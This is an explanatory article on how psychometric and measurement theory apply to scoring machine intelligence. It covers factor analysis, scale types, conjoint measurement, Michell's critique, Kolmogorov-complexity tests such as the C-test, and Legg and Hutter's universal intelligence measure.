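# Formal measurement scales for the factors of machine intelligence

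## How intelligence has been tested in people and machines

Formal measurement scales for machine intelligence are attempts to replace the word "intelligent" with a list of named abilities, each measured on a numerical scale. A system would have one value for reasoning and another for knowledge, much as a medical chart gives height and blood pressure instead of "healthy". The idea comes mostly from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that has built and studied tests of human mental abilities for more than a century. It is still unclear whether its methods carry over to machines. That depends on whether intelligence splits into separate abilities at all, whether the split found in people also holds for software, and whether anyone can give the resulting numbers a fixed meaning.

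The everyday meaning of "intelligent" offers little help in measuring intelligence. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, note that people who call someone intelligent usually mean that the person does better than average in demanding fields such as mathematics or chess, but that people also use the word to distinguish humans from animals. The psychologist David Wechsler's 1944 definition covers purposeful action, rational thought and effective dealing with the environment, which is too broad to show how much more intelligent one program is than another.

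### The vocabulary of testing

Reasoning ability is a construct, which is a property that testers infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. The National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado gives sadness as an example. Nobody can measure sadness directly, but hours of sleep, changes in eating and a person's own account all give evidence of it. An item is one question or task in a test, such as a word in a spelling test, and the raw score is usually the number of items a person gets right.

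A factor is a hidden variable that researchers infer from how several measurements vary together. For example, taller adults tend to have larger shoe sizes and longer arms, so one unmeasured factor, "body size", summarises much of the difference between people on all three measurements. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for deriving a few factors from many measurements.

An ability is a property of the test-taker that, together with the difficulty of an item, determines the chance of success. A high jumper's chance of clearing the bar, for example, depends on the jumper's skill and the height of the bar. A raw score mixes the two, since a jumper may clear nine bars out of ten because of skill or because the bars were low.

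Testers interpret a score by comparing it with other scores or with a stated standard. A norm-referenced score gives a position within a population, as when a doctor tells parents that their baby is heavier than 70% of babies of the same age. A criterion-referenced score compares performance with a description of what the person should be able to do. In a driving test, for example, a candidate who parks and brakes correctly passes, however well the other candidates drove.

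The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is norm-referenced. The test's publisher gives it to a large sample of people, finds the average raw score *m* and the standard deviation *s* (a measure of how widely scores spread), and converts each raw score *x* by the formula

IQ = 100 + 15 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

If the average person gets 30 items right and the standard deviation is 6, someone with 36 right has an IQ of 115. If the publisher had picked harder items, this person's raw score would have fallen, but so would everybody else's, and the IQ would have been roughly the same. Because an IQ compares a person with a population, it depends much less than a raw score does on which items are in the test.

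### From one general factor to a hierarchy

The study of mental factors began in 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared pupils' standing in four school subjects with their musical talent and their skill at telling two nearly identical tones apart. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means that two sets of results agree perfectly and 0 means that they have no tendency to go together.

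| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen numbers are positive, a pattern that psychologists now call the positive manifold. The numbers also fall fairly steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman inferred that every performance draws to some degree on one common function, plus something specific to the task at hand. In modern notation the common function is the general factor, *g*, and each test *i* has a loading *a<sub>i</sub>* that expresses how strongly the test depends on it. If *g* is all that two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings:

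*r<sub>ij</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* *a<sub>j</sub>*

This means the product of the classics–pitch and French–music correlations should equal the product of the classics–music and French–pitch correlations, because both products contain the same four loadings. In the table, the first product is 0.66 × 0.57, or about 0.38, and the second is 0.63 × 0.65, or about 0.41, which is close.

The central correlations rested on only 22 pupils, and Spearman wrote that the result needed far wider support before anyone could accept it as a general principle. The positive manifold, at least, got that support. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, Kyllonen describes positive correlations between cognitive tests as universal and says the general factor accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any one test. The cause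 of this pattern is less certain. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental "bonds", and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. This explanation does not require a single general capacity.

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, objected to the restriction to one factor. His method lets the data decide how many factors are necessary. With several independent factors, the correlation between two tests becomes a sum with one term per factor:

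*r<sub>ij</sub>* = *a<sub>i1</sub>* *a<sub>j1</sub>* + *a<sub>i2</sub>* *a<sub>j2</sub>* + …

Spearman's formula is the special case with a single term. When Thurstone reanalysed twenty tests that another researcher had used to defend the single-factor theory, he needed two factors, and the tests formed a verbal cluster and a perceptual cluster.

Thurstone accepted that intelligence tests have something in common. Since they all correlate positively, an analyst can always describe them so that one factor stands out. But he objected that this factor changes with the choice of tests. A researcher can assemble several batteries, each of which fits Spearman's formula and so has its own *g*, then take a few tests from each and find that the mixture needs more than one factor. Choosing which of the original factors to call "general" is then statistically arbitrary. The same problem arises when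 researchers look for a general factor in the scores of AI models. By 1938 Thurstone had settled on seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

Later researchers reconciled the two positions by arranging the factors in a hierarchy, so that a test score could depend on a general factor, a narrower group factor and something specific to the test. Raymond Cattell and John Horn worked mainly on the middle level, where they separated fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) from crystallised ability (acquired knowledge). John Carroll then reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of research and in 1993 published a hierarchy of three strata, with *g* at the top, eight broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Kyllonen describes Carroll's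 synthesis as resting largely on informed but subjective decisions about which factors overlapped in content.

The standard framework today, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, combines these two lines of work. According to Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, it now has *g* at the top, 17 broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge (the current name for crystallised ability), short-term working memory and processing speed. They use the theory only to classify tests and say it does not explain why mathematical skill develops.

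Horn and Carroll shared the CHC label but disagreed about *g*. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the label with them in 1999 for practical reasons, while two test batteries were in development. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that didn't correspond to any ability in the brain. Carroll defended *g* but accepted that it might be a "mathematical artifact". Critics have also called the theory circular, because publishers designed the Woodcock-Johnson tests around it and researchers then used data from those tests to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on the tests, thinks this criticism is out of date. He cites an analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests.

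That is good evidence that the tests group as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that the groups are separate working parts of a mind. Wendy Johnson, who helped to design a rival model, holds that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it", because no task measures only one ability. Researchers derived CHC theory from people's test scores. It describes how humans differ from one another, and nothing in its derivation guarantees that programs differ in the same ways.

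### Testing machines

AI researchers have mostly used two other approaches. One follows Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by conversation. The other, more practical approach is to give several programs the same problems and compare the results. Besold and colleagues observe that this requires no view on whether any of the programs is intelligent. Benchmarks grew out of this second approach. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and the usual score is average accuracy, the percentage of items that a system gets right.

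A few people proposed giving machines human intelligence tests. In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski argued for "psychometric AI", in which an agent counts as intelligent if and only if it does well on all established, validated tests of mental ability. In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to submit their systems to an IQ test. In the harder version of his challenge, the programmers would not see the test beforehand. This precaution made sense because Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe had shown in 2003 that a program written for the purpose could score well on IQ tests without being able to do much else.

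A short IQ test is informative about a person only because of the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of cognitive task to do well on others. Someone who completes visual patterns well probably also reads well, so a tester can infer a lot from a few tasks. The same inference fails for a program built for a particular task, because its score there doesn't indicate how well it would do on others. A milder form of this problem in human testing is teaching to the test, which in Kyllonen's account raises test performance without raising the construct behind it.

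A second obstacle is that machines have no normative population, so Besold and colleagues call the notion of an average machine "ridiculous". Anyone could move the average by writing more programs or copying one a thousand times. Using human norms instead produces scores with no clear meaning, such as a machine IQ of 20 or 524. Item difficulty has the same human bias, since psychologists usually define it by the percentage of people in a sample who solve the item. Arithmetic separates strong from weak human test-takers but provides almost no information about a computer. Besold and colleagues would prefer tests that suit any kind of system, with human testing as a special case.

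### Why a benchmark average is not an ability

AI developers therefore report the raw percentage, with no population behind it to absorb the choice of items. Suppose a benchmark contains items at several levels of difficulty. Write *w<sub>k</sub>* for the share of items at level *k*, and *p<sub>k</sub>* for the chance that a given system solves an item at that level. The expected score is then

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + …

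The *p* values depend on the system, but the *w* values are entirely up to whoever compiled the benchmark. An invented example with two levels shows how much that choice can matter. System A solves 99% of easy mathematics problems and 40% of hard ones, while System B solves 90% and 55%.

| "Mathematics" benchmark | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy items, 20% hard | 87% | 83% |
| 20% easy items, 80% hard | 52% | 62% |

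Both benchmarks could fairly be called "mathematics". System A's score is excellent on the first and mediocre on the second, though the system is the same. The order of the two systems also reverses, so the average score does not reliably show which is better at mathematics.

The compiler chooses the content of the problems as well as their difficulty. If the problems are set in long stories, the score partly reflects reading ability, which psychometricians call construct-irrelevant variance. If they are all algebra, the score leaves out most of the subject, which is called construct underrepresentation. Besold and colleagues raise the related problem that it is unclear whether a program that excels in a few domains and fails elsewhere is more or less capable than one that is passable everywhere. An average score can rank the two programs, but the ranking depends on the mix of items, and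 often nobody has justified that mix.

Average accuracy is good enough for comparing two systems on one set of problems, but a scale of mathematical ability needs more. Its makers have to choose the ability and give some reason for treating it as one thing. They need an ordering from less to more for both items and systems, and a unit, because without one the numbers give only ranks, not distances. They also need a way to estimate a system's position from a limited number of right and wrong answers. Finally, they need evidence that the number measures the ability it is named after, which is roughly what the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) in the United States calls validity.

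## What makes a set of numbers a measurement scale

It is hard to say when the numbers assigned to AI systems have a unit, so that a gain of ten points means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Psychologists faced the same problem with sensations. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether it was possible to measure sensations. Its 19 members used a loudness scale as their test case and still disagreed when they finished in 1940. One member wrote that a law linking the strength of a sensation to the strength of a sound was meaningless without a definition of what it meant to add sensations.

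The American psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped devise the loudness scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that the committee had been arguing about the meaning of "measurement". He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing the information they carry.

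### Stevens's four scales

| Scale | Changes that leave the scale intact | What the numbers support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any exchange of labels | Counting the cases in each class | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Also "more" and "less", medians | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Also differences, means, standard deviations | Temperature in Celsius |
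| Ratio | *x*′ = *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Also ratios | Length |

Measurement theorists call the changes in the second column permissible transformations. These transformations determine the third column, because a conclusion should not depend on which of several equally good sets of numbers someone chose. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of inches and centimetres, which are equally legitimate ways to represent length.

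Temperature shows the difference between interval and ratio scales. Suppose a day warms from 10°C to 20°C and then to 30°C. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 86. The two rises are equal in either unit. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" only reflects where the Celsius scale puts its zero. A ratio scale needs a zero that isn't arbitrary. That condition is hard to meet for designers of AI tests who claim ratio properties for their levels of task demand.

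An ordinal scale gives only the order of its levels, so which of two systems has the higher mean can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose evaluators rate two systems on two tasks, using ordinal levels from 0 to 4. System A reaches levels 1 and 4, and System B reaches level 3 on both, so the means are 2.5 for A and 3 for B. If the top level is relabelled 10, the order of the levels stays the same, but A's mean rises to 5.5 while B's is still 3. A higher mean of ordinal levels therefore doesn't by itself show which system is ahead. Some comparisons hold under any labels that keep the order. If B had reached levels 3 and 4, its mean would always be higher than A's, because its lower level is above A's lower level and its higher level is the same as A's.

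Stevens didn't want to ban such averages, since they often lead to useful results. He warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. He classified intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the same classification to AI. Leaderboard ranks are ordinal, while training time, energy use and the number of parameters in a model are ratio scales. A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale if it is read as a count of solved items, since 80% is twice as many items as 40%. Without further evidence, it is at best an ordinal measure of ability, because a rise from 40% to 50% may take a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 80% to 90%.

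### Numbers that mirror relations

Stevens's table lists what follows from having an interval scale, but it doesn't show how to establish that a scale is an interval scale. The representational theory of measurement, which Luce, Suppes and their colleagues developed in detail, tries to explain how. Its central idea is that numbers must reflect the relations among the things measured.

Length is the standard illustration. Put two straight rods side by side, and one sticks out or they match. Lay two rods end to end, and they form a longer rod. A measure of length is a function *φ* that gives each rod a number so that

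- *φ*(*a*) > *φ*(*b*) exactly when rod *a* is longer than rod *b*
- *φ*(*a* and *b* end to end) = *φ*(*a*) + *φ*(*b*)

Theorists first list the facts about rods that make such a function possible. For example, if *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. They then prove a representation theorem, which establishes that a suitable function exists whenever these facts hold, and a uniqueness theorem, which establishes which other functions would work equally well. For length, the only choice is the unit, which is why length is a ratio scale.

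Even an ordinal scale can fail this kind of test. For example, a hypothetical leaderboard might rank one system above another if it wins on more tasks. Suppose the order is A, B, C on the first task, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No three numbers can represent this, because A's would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's. Perrier warns that a single scale of capability may not exist for this sort of reason.

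### Finding a unit without adding anything

Abilities have no counterpart to laying rods end to end. Putting two AI systems side by side doesn't produce one with the sum of their reasoning abilities. The committee member made this complaint about sensations, and for a long time it seemed to rule out any unit for mental attributes.

In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced a method they called additive conjoint measurement. It requires only an ordering of outcomes that depend on two things. In testing, the outcome is the success rate, which depends on the system and the item. If *θ<sub>s</sub>* is the ability of system *s* and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the easiness of item *i* (the opposite of its difficulty), the question is whether values exist for which the sums *θ<sub>s</sub>* + *e<sub>i</sub>* fall in the same order as the success rates.

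One requirement is that the systems come in the same order on every item, and the items in the same order for every system. A stronger one is double cancellation. Take systems *a*, *b* and *c* and items *x*, *y* and *z*, and suppose that *a* does at least as well on *y* as *b* does on *x*, and that *b* does at least as well on *z* as *c* does on *y*. If abilities and easiness add, then

*θ<sub>a</sub>* + *e<sub>y</sub>* ≥ *θ<sub>b</sub>* + *e<sub>x</sub>*

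*θ<sub>b</sub>* + *e<sub>z</sub>* ≥ *θ<sub>c</sub>* + *e<sub>y</sub>*

Adding the two lines and cancelling *θ<sub>b</sub>* and *e<sub>y</sub>*, which appear on both sides, gives

*θ<sub>a</sub>* + *e<sub>z</sub>* ≥ *θ<sub>c</sub>* + *e<sub>x</sub>*

So *a* must do at least as well on *z* as *c* does on *x*. Testers can check this prediction against success rates without knowing any of the abilities. The following invented results contradict it.

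| | Item *x* (hard) | Item *y* (medium) | Item *z* (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System *a* | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| System *b* | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| System *c* | 55% | 65% | 80% |

The rankings here are clear, since *c* is the best system on every item and *z* is the easiest item for every system. The two conditions also hold, because 35% is more than 30% and 70% is more than 65%. But *a* solves *z* only 50% of the time, while *c* solves *x* 55% of the time, so no choice of abilities and easiness can reproduce this order by addition.

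If *a* had solved *z* 60% of the time, abilities of 0, 2 and 6 and easiness values of 0, 3 and 8 would be a solution, because their nine sums are in the same order as the success rates. Other values would fit such a small table too. With enough finely graded systems and items, and under some technical conditions, the values are fixed except for the unit and the zero points, by Luce and Tukey's theorem, so they form an interval scale. The unit comes from trade-offs between ability and easiness, since two gaps in ability are equal if the same change of item makes up for both.

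### Whether abilities are quantities at all

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) that psychologists have mostly skipped this kind of test. He says the scientific task in measurement is to find out whether an attribute is a quantity, meaning that its magnitudes add up and stand in ratios to one another. The instrumental task is to build a procedure for estimating those magnitudes. In his account, psychologists went straight to the instrumental task.

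Michell blames Stevens's definition of measurement for making it respectable to assume that psychological attributes are quantitative. If any assignment of numbers by rule is measurement, nobody has to ask whether the attribute has the structure of a quantity. Of the 44 books defining measurement that he found in one European university's psychology library, 39 followed Stevens's pattern. None resembled the definition in physics, where to measure something is to find its ratio to a unit of the same kind. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) calls psychometrics pathological because psychometricians accept the hypothesis that these attributes are quantitative without seriously testing it, and hardly notice that it is a hypothesis.

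An attribute can be ordered without being a quantity. A colonel outranks a major and a major outranks a captain, but it makes no sense to ask whether the two gaps are equal. *Thorndike's Credo*, a critique of the assumptions behind mental testing, calls the belief that every ordered attribute is a quantity the "psychometrician's fallacy".

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept much of this criticism where researchers simply add up item scores, but reject it for item response theory, the family of models that estimate ability and difficulty together. These models assume that ability is quantitative, make predictions about right and wrong answers, and often fail when researchers compare them with data. Each comparison tests several assumptions at once, such as the shape of the curve relating ability to the chance of a right answer and the existence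 of only one ability, but the same is true of tests of most scientific hypotheses. They also point out that the Rasch model, the simplest of the family, is a probabilistic version of additive conjoint measurement.

Their reply depends on realism about latent variables, the view that an ability exists whether or not anyone measures it. For a realist, double cancellation is a useful check in some cases but not part of what measurement means. They imagine an item that some of the most intelligent people get wrong because they look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended. Intelligent people may then find it harder than a second item, while everyone else finds it easier. That violates additivity, yet the item can still carry information about intelligence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that latent variable models are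 consistent only under a realist interpretation. Like the CHC factors, such a variable may describe only how people differ, not a process inside any one person. A factor that separates AI systems may likewise describe only how those systems differ, not a process inside any one of them.

In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) examined six textbooks and found that none of them mentions the possibility that a model fits badly because the attribute is not a quantity. A good fit is weak evidence that the attribute is a quantity, because Michell had earlier written attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and people's responses to them fitted a quantitative model almost perfectly.

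He argues that a test reveals distances between abilities only when success is uncertain. If a system always solves an item, the tester learns only that its ability is at least equal to the item's difficulty, which is a fact about order. Even when success is uncertain, the model needs an assumed curve to turn probabilities into distances. Suppose three systems solve the same item 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. On the logistic curve, which the Rasch model uses, the two steps in ability are equal. On the complementary log-log curve, another standard choice in statistics, the second step is only about three quarters as large as the first. The tester can find out which curve is right only with results on many items, and only if conditions such as double cancellation hold.

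Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a quantity can exist without additivity, but this does little to justify a unit, because a model can fit well even when the attribute has only an order. Michell has the better argument here, and AI evaluators can act on it more easily than psychologists can. People remember items they have seen, so Borsboom and Mellenbergh treat endless independent repetitions as a thought experiment, but an evaluator can reset a program and run the same item a thousand times. Sampling error would still make close comparisons uncertain, but evaluators could fill in a table like the one above for many systems and items and look for violations.

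The history of temperature suggests a different reply to Michell. Thermometer makers, as Stevens noted, mark off equal intervals of temperature by equal volumes of expansion. But to check that a liquid expands equally for equal rises in temperature, they would already need a reliable thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists gradually solved this problem. They started with instruments that showed only whether something was warmer or colder, used these to develop better thermometers and better theories of heat, and then used the theories to correct the thermometers. If scale and theory develop together, it is unreasonable to demand proof that an ability is a quantity before anyone tries to measure it. Michell himself says that the evidence for temperature being a quantity is entirely indirect.

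Physicists could use a theory of heat to correct their instruments, but psychometrics lacks a comparable theory of abilities. In Michell's account, item response models assume nothing about the abilities they estimate except that they are quantities. Agreement among researchers can't replace such a theory. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that many scales and units rest on consensus and states that there is no objection in principle to basing scales for cognitive abilities on it too. Researchers can agree on the size of a unit, including one they recalibrate against human performance, but their agreement can't make abilities add up as lengths do.

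### A measurement theory for AI

Perrier's paper outlines a programme to bring these ideas into AI evaluation, which he describes as a "wild-west" of results that nobody can compare. He wants to combine the representational theory with psychometrics, with the engineering science of units and calibration, and with measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability.

The programme separates direct from indirect measurement. An engineer can read voltage or energy use from a calibrated instrument, and can read a model's weights from its files. Capability and trustworthiness are constructs, so evaluators can measure them only indirectly. Direct measurements aren't automatically more useful, since evaluators can learn little about what a model can do from its weights alone.

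Perrier sorts the things one might measure into five layers. The physical layer, at the bottom, consists of chips and power supplies and is measured in ordinary engineering units. The systems layer above it has properties such as delay and throughput. Next come the model layer, which includes weights and the gradients that change them in training, and the task layer, which covers answers and actions. The contextual layer, at the top, covers properties whose definitions are still unsettled, such as cooperation between systems or alignment with human values. The methods shift from physics towards psychometrics at the higher layers, and Perrier leaves open how measurements at one layer relate to those at another.

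One of his proposals, which would be easy to adopt, is that anyone who publishes a measurement should state the set of things it applies to, the number system, the rule that maps one onto the other, and the transformations that leave the meaning unchanged. For a leaderboard, those transformations would be any that keep the order, so readers would know that the gaps between ranks carry no information.

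Perrier defines an "AI observable" as a measurable function from the possible states of a system to the real numbers, and suggests that vague notions such as "understanding" must take this form before anyone can compare systems on them. This requirement is weaker than it seems, because "measurable" is a technical term meaning roughly that the function is regular enough for probabilities to apply to it. Even average accuracy on a badly chosen benchmark qualifies. The definition excludes ideas that nobody has turned into numbers, but meeting it doesn't establish that the numbers form an interval scale, or even that they measure understanding.

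Perrier also claims that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose. The System A and System B example supports a modest version of this claim, because the choice of labels decided which system scored higher. A stronger version would define capability as just the score on a chosen test, so two groups using different tests could never disagree about how capable a system is. Perrier doesn't go that far. He adopts a "methodological realism" on which AI systems have stable hidden attributes, and he treats consistent and predictive results as evidence for them. His position is therefore close to Borsboom's and open to Michell's objection, because a score can be consistent and predictive even when the attribute has only an order. The paper doesn't apply its framework to any system, so it gives no example of an AI capability that passes the tests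 for an interval scale.

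## Deriving a scale of intelligence from the theory of computation

Since the late 1990s, a few computer scientists have tried to calculate a test item's difficulty from the item itself, so that they could test any kind of system without a human sample. They express difficulty in bits, the unit for the length of a computer program. If this works, it supplies a theory of what makes one problem harder than another, which Michell found missing from item response models.

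### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros. Its complexity is low, because a short program can print a zero over and over in a loop. A long random string has high complexity, because it has no pattern to exploit and the program must contain more or less the whole string. In symbols,

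*K*(*x*) = the smallest *l*(*p*) for which *U*(*p*) = *x*

where *l*(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits and *U* is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs the program.

Complexity matters for testing because many test questions have more than one defensible answer. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Testers apply Occam's razor and mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler, and Kolmogorov complexity provides a numerical measure of that simplicity.

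The choice of reference machine can change a string's complexity, but only by a limited amount. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it has a translation program. If that program is *c* bits long, switching machines adds at most *c* bits to the complexity of any string. This result, the invariance theorem, makes the choice of machine unimportant for very long strings. But test items are usually short, so the translation program can be longer than the programs that testers want to compare.

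A more basic difficulty is that no program can calculate *K* for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for *x*, one would have to run all the shorter programs and see whether any prints *x*. Some run forever, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that merely need more time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, describe a popular substitute, Levin's *Kt*, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time adds one bit. *Kt* is computable because, once a search has found one program that prints the string, any better program must be both short and quick, so only a finite number of candidates remain. The search can still take far too long in practice.

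### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built the first test of this type, the C-test, in 1998. The "C" stands for comprehension, which they defined as finding the dominant pattern in a body of evidence. The items look like those in an ordinary IQ test. One series with a *Kt* of 9 runs a, d, g, j, and the answer is m, because each step moves three letters forward. A series with a *Kt* of 12 runs a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a series that goes backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that goes forward two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the answer is g.

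A program generated the series and calculated their complexity before anyone took the test. The designers accepted a series only if no other pattern of similar complexity explained all of it. This removed items with two reasonable answers and made the results depend less, though still somewhat, on the choice of reference machine.

When the designers gave the test to people, the results correlated highly with their scores on a standard IQ test. This is encouraging, but given the positive manifold, almost any reasoning test should correlate fairly highly with IQ. The correlation also doesn't show that bits of *Kt* are equal steps in difficulty. The designers had planned to test machines too, until the discovery that a simple program could pass IQ tests made them doubt that letter series were enough. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test may cover only part of intelligence.

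### Separate factors from one definition of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo tried to extend the method to other abilities in *On the computational measurement of intelligence factors* (2000). The paper was part of a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Meystel and Messina, who edited the proceedings, wrote in *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* that engineers and researchers were dissatisfied with evaluation methods taken from control systems.

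The paper defines the difficulty of a problem as the complexity of the explanation of its answer, again using a variant of Levin's measure. It concentrates on two factors, inductive and deductive ability. In an inductive problem, such as a letter series, the explanation is the pattern behind the evidence. In a deductive problem, the explanation is the derivation of the answer from the given premises. Testers could therefore give a system problems of increasing difficulty for each factor and express both results in the same unit.

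The two abilities are hard to separate in practice. Anyone who guesses a pattern has to use deduction to work out what it predicts and compare that with the series, while remembering the series. A low inductive score could therefore come from weak deduction or poor memory. The paper discusses how to separate such dependencies, but it is more an outline than a finished test battery.

Thurstone derived his factors from test scores, whereas Hernández-Orallo defined his in advance by the kind of explanation a problem needs. His factors therefore do not depend on a human population. But the definitions do not guarantee that systems' scores on different inductive problems will correlate, so researchers would still have to check whether "inductive ability" behaves as one ability.

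### Universal intelligence

A letter series tests only prediction, and the test-taker's answers don't affect what comes next. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that also covered planning and exploration. They surveyed informal definitions of intelligence and summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

They describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. The best policy is always to guess one if the coins are fair, but another guess may be better if they are biased, and the agent has to learn this from the results.

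The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, a rule that selects the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
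- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

This score has the same form as a benchmark average, but the theory of computation is supposed to determine the weights. The score also doesn't depend on any population, so it doesn't require an average machine.

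Υ is incomputable because *K* is, but Legg and Hutter argue that Υ still ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, since chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learner that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, has the maximum score. Legg and Hutter leave open where humans would rank, since human brains are specialised for human senses.

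### How the reference machine changes the ranking

An invented case with only three environments shows how the weights work.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Agent A's score is 0.4/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/64, or about 0.170. Agent B's is 0.7/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.2/64, or about 0.191. A does much better in two of the three environments, but B scores higher overall because the simplest environment has more weight than the other two together.

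Now suppose the tester uses a different reference machine, on which the first environment takes 4 bits and the second takes 2, so their weights swap. Both agents behave exactly as before, but A's score rises to 0.264 and B's falls to 0.097, so A now leads by a wide margin.

The invariance theorem does not prevent this. It limits the change in complexity to a constant number of bits, but complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a change of *c* bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2<sup>*c*</sup>. A very short translator of ten bits can therefore change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the constant to be small for reasonable machines, but two bits were enough to reverse the order above.

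Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem has no bound. Their proof works for any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing the left button. It uses an environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture of environments while the agent presses left, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent presses any other button. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very large weight.

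An agent such as AIXI that relies on those weights will keep pressing left. In one version of the construction, the agent assigns a probability of about 99% to the punishing environment. As long as it presses left, the punishing environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture, so no observation lowers that probability. Pressing another button therefore has an expected reward of less than 0.01, and the agent does it only if it expects almost no reward from pressing left.

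With a suitable choice of machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while the AIXI agent built for a different machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter therefore call this measure of intelligence "entirely subjective".

Prediction depends less on the choice of machine. A system that predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it eventually corrects a bad starting assumption, and changing the machine adds only a constant to the limit on its errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never find out that an action it avoided was safe. The C-test's letter series therefore have a firmer theoretical basis than the more ambitious measure.

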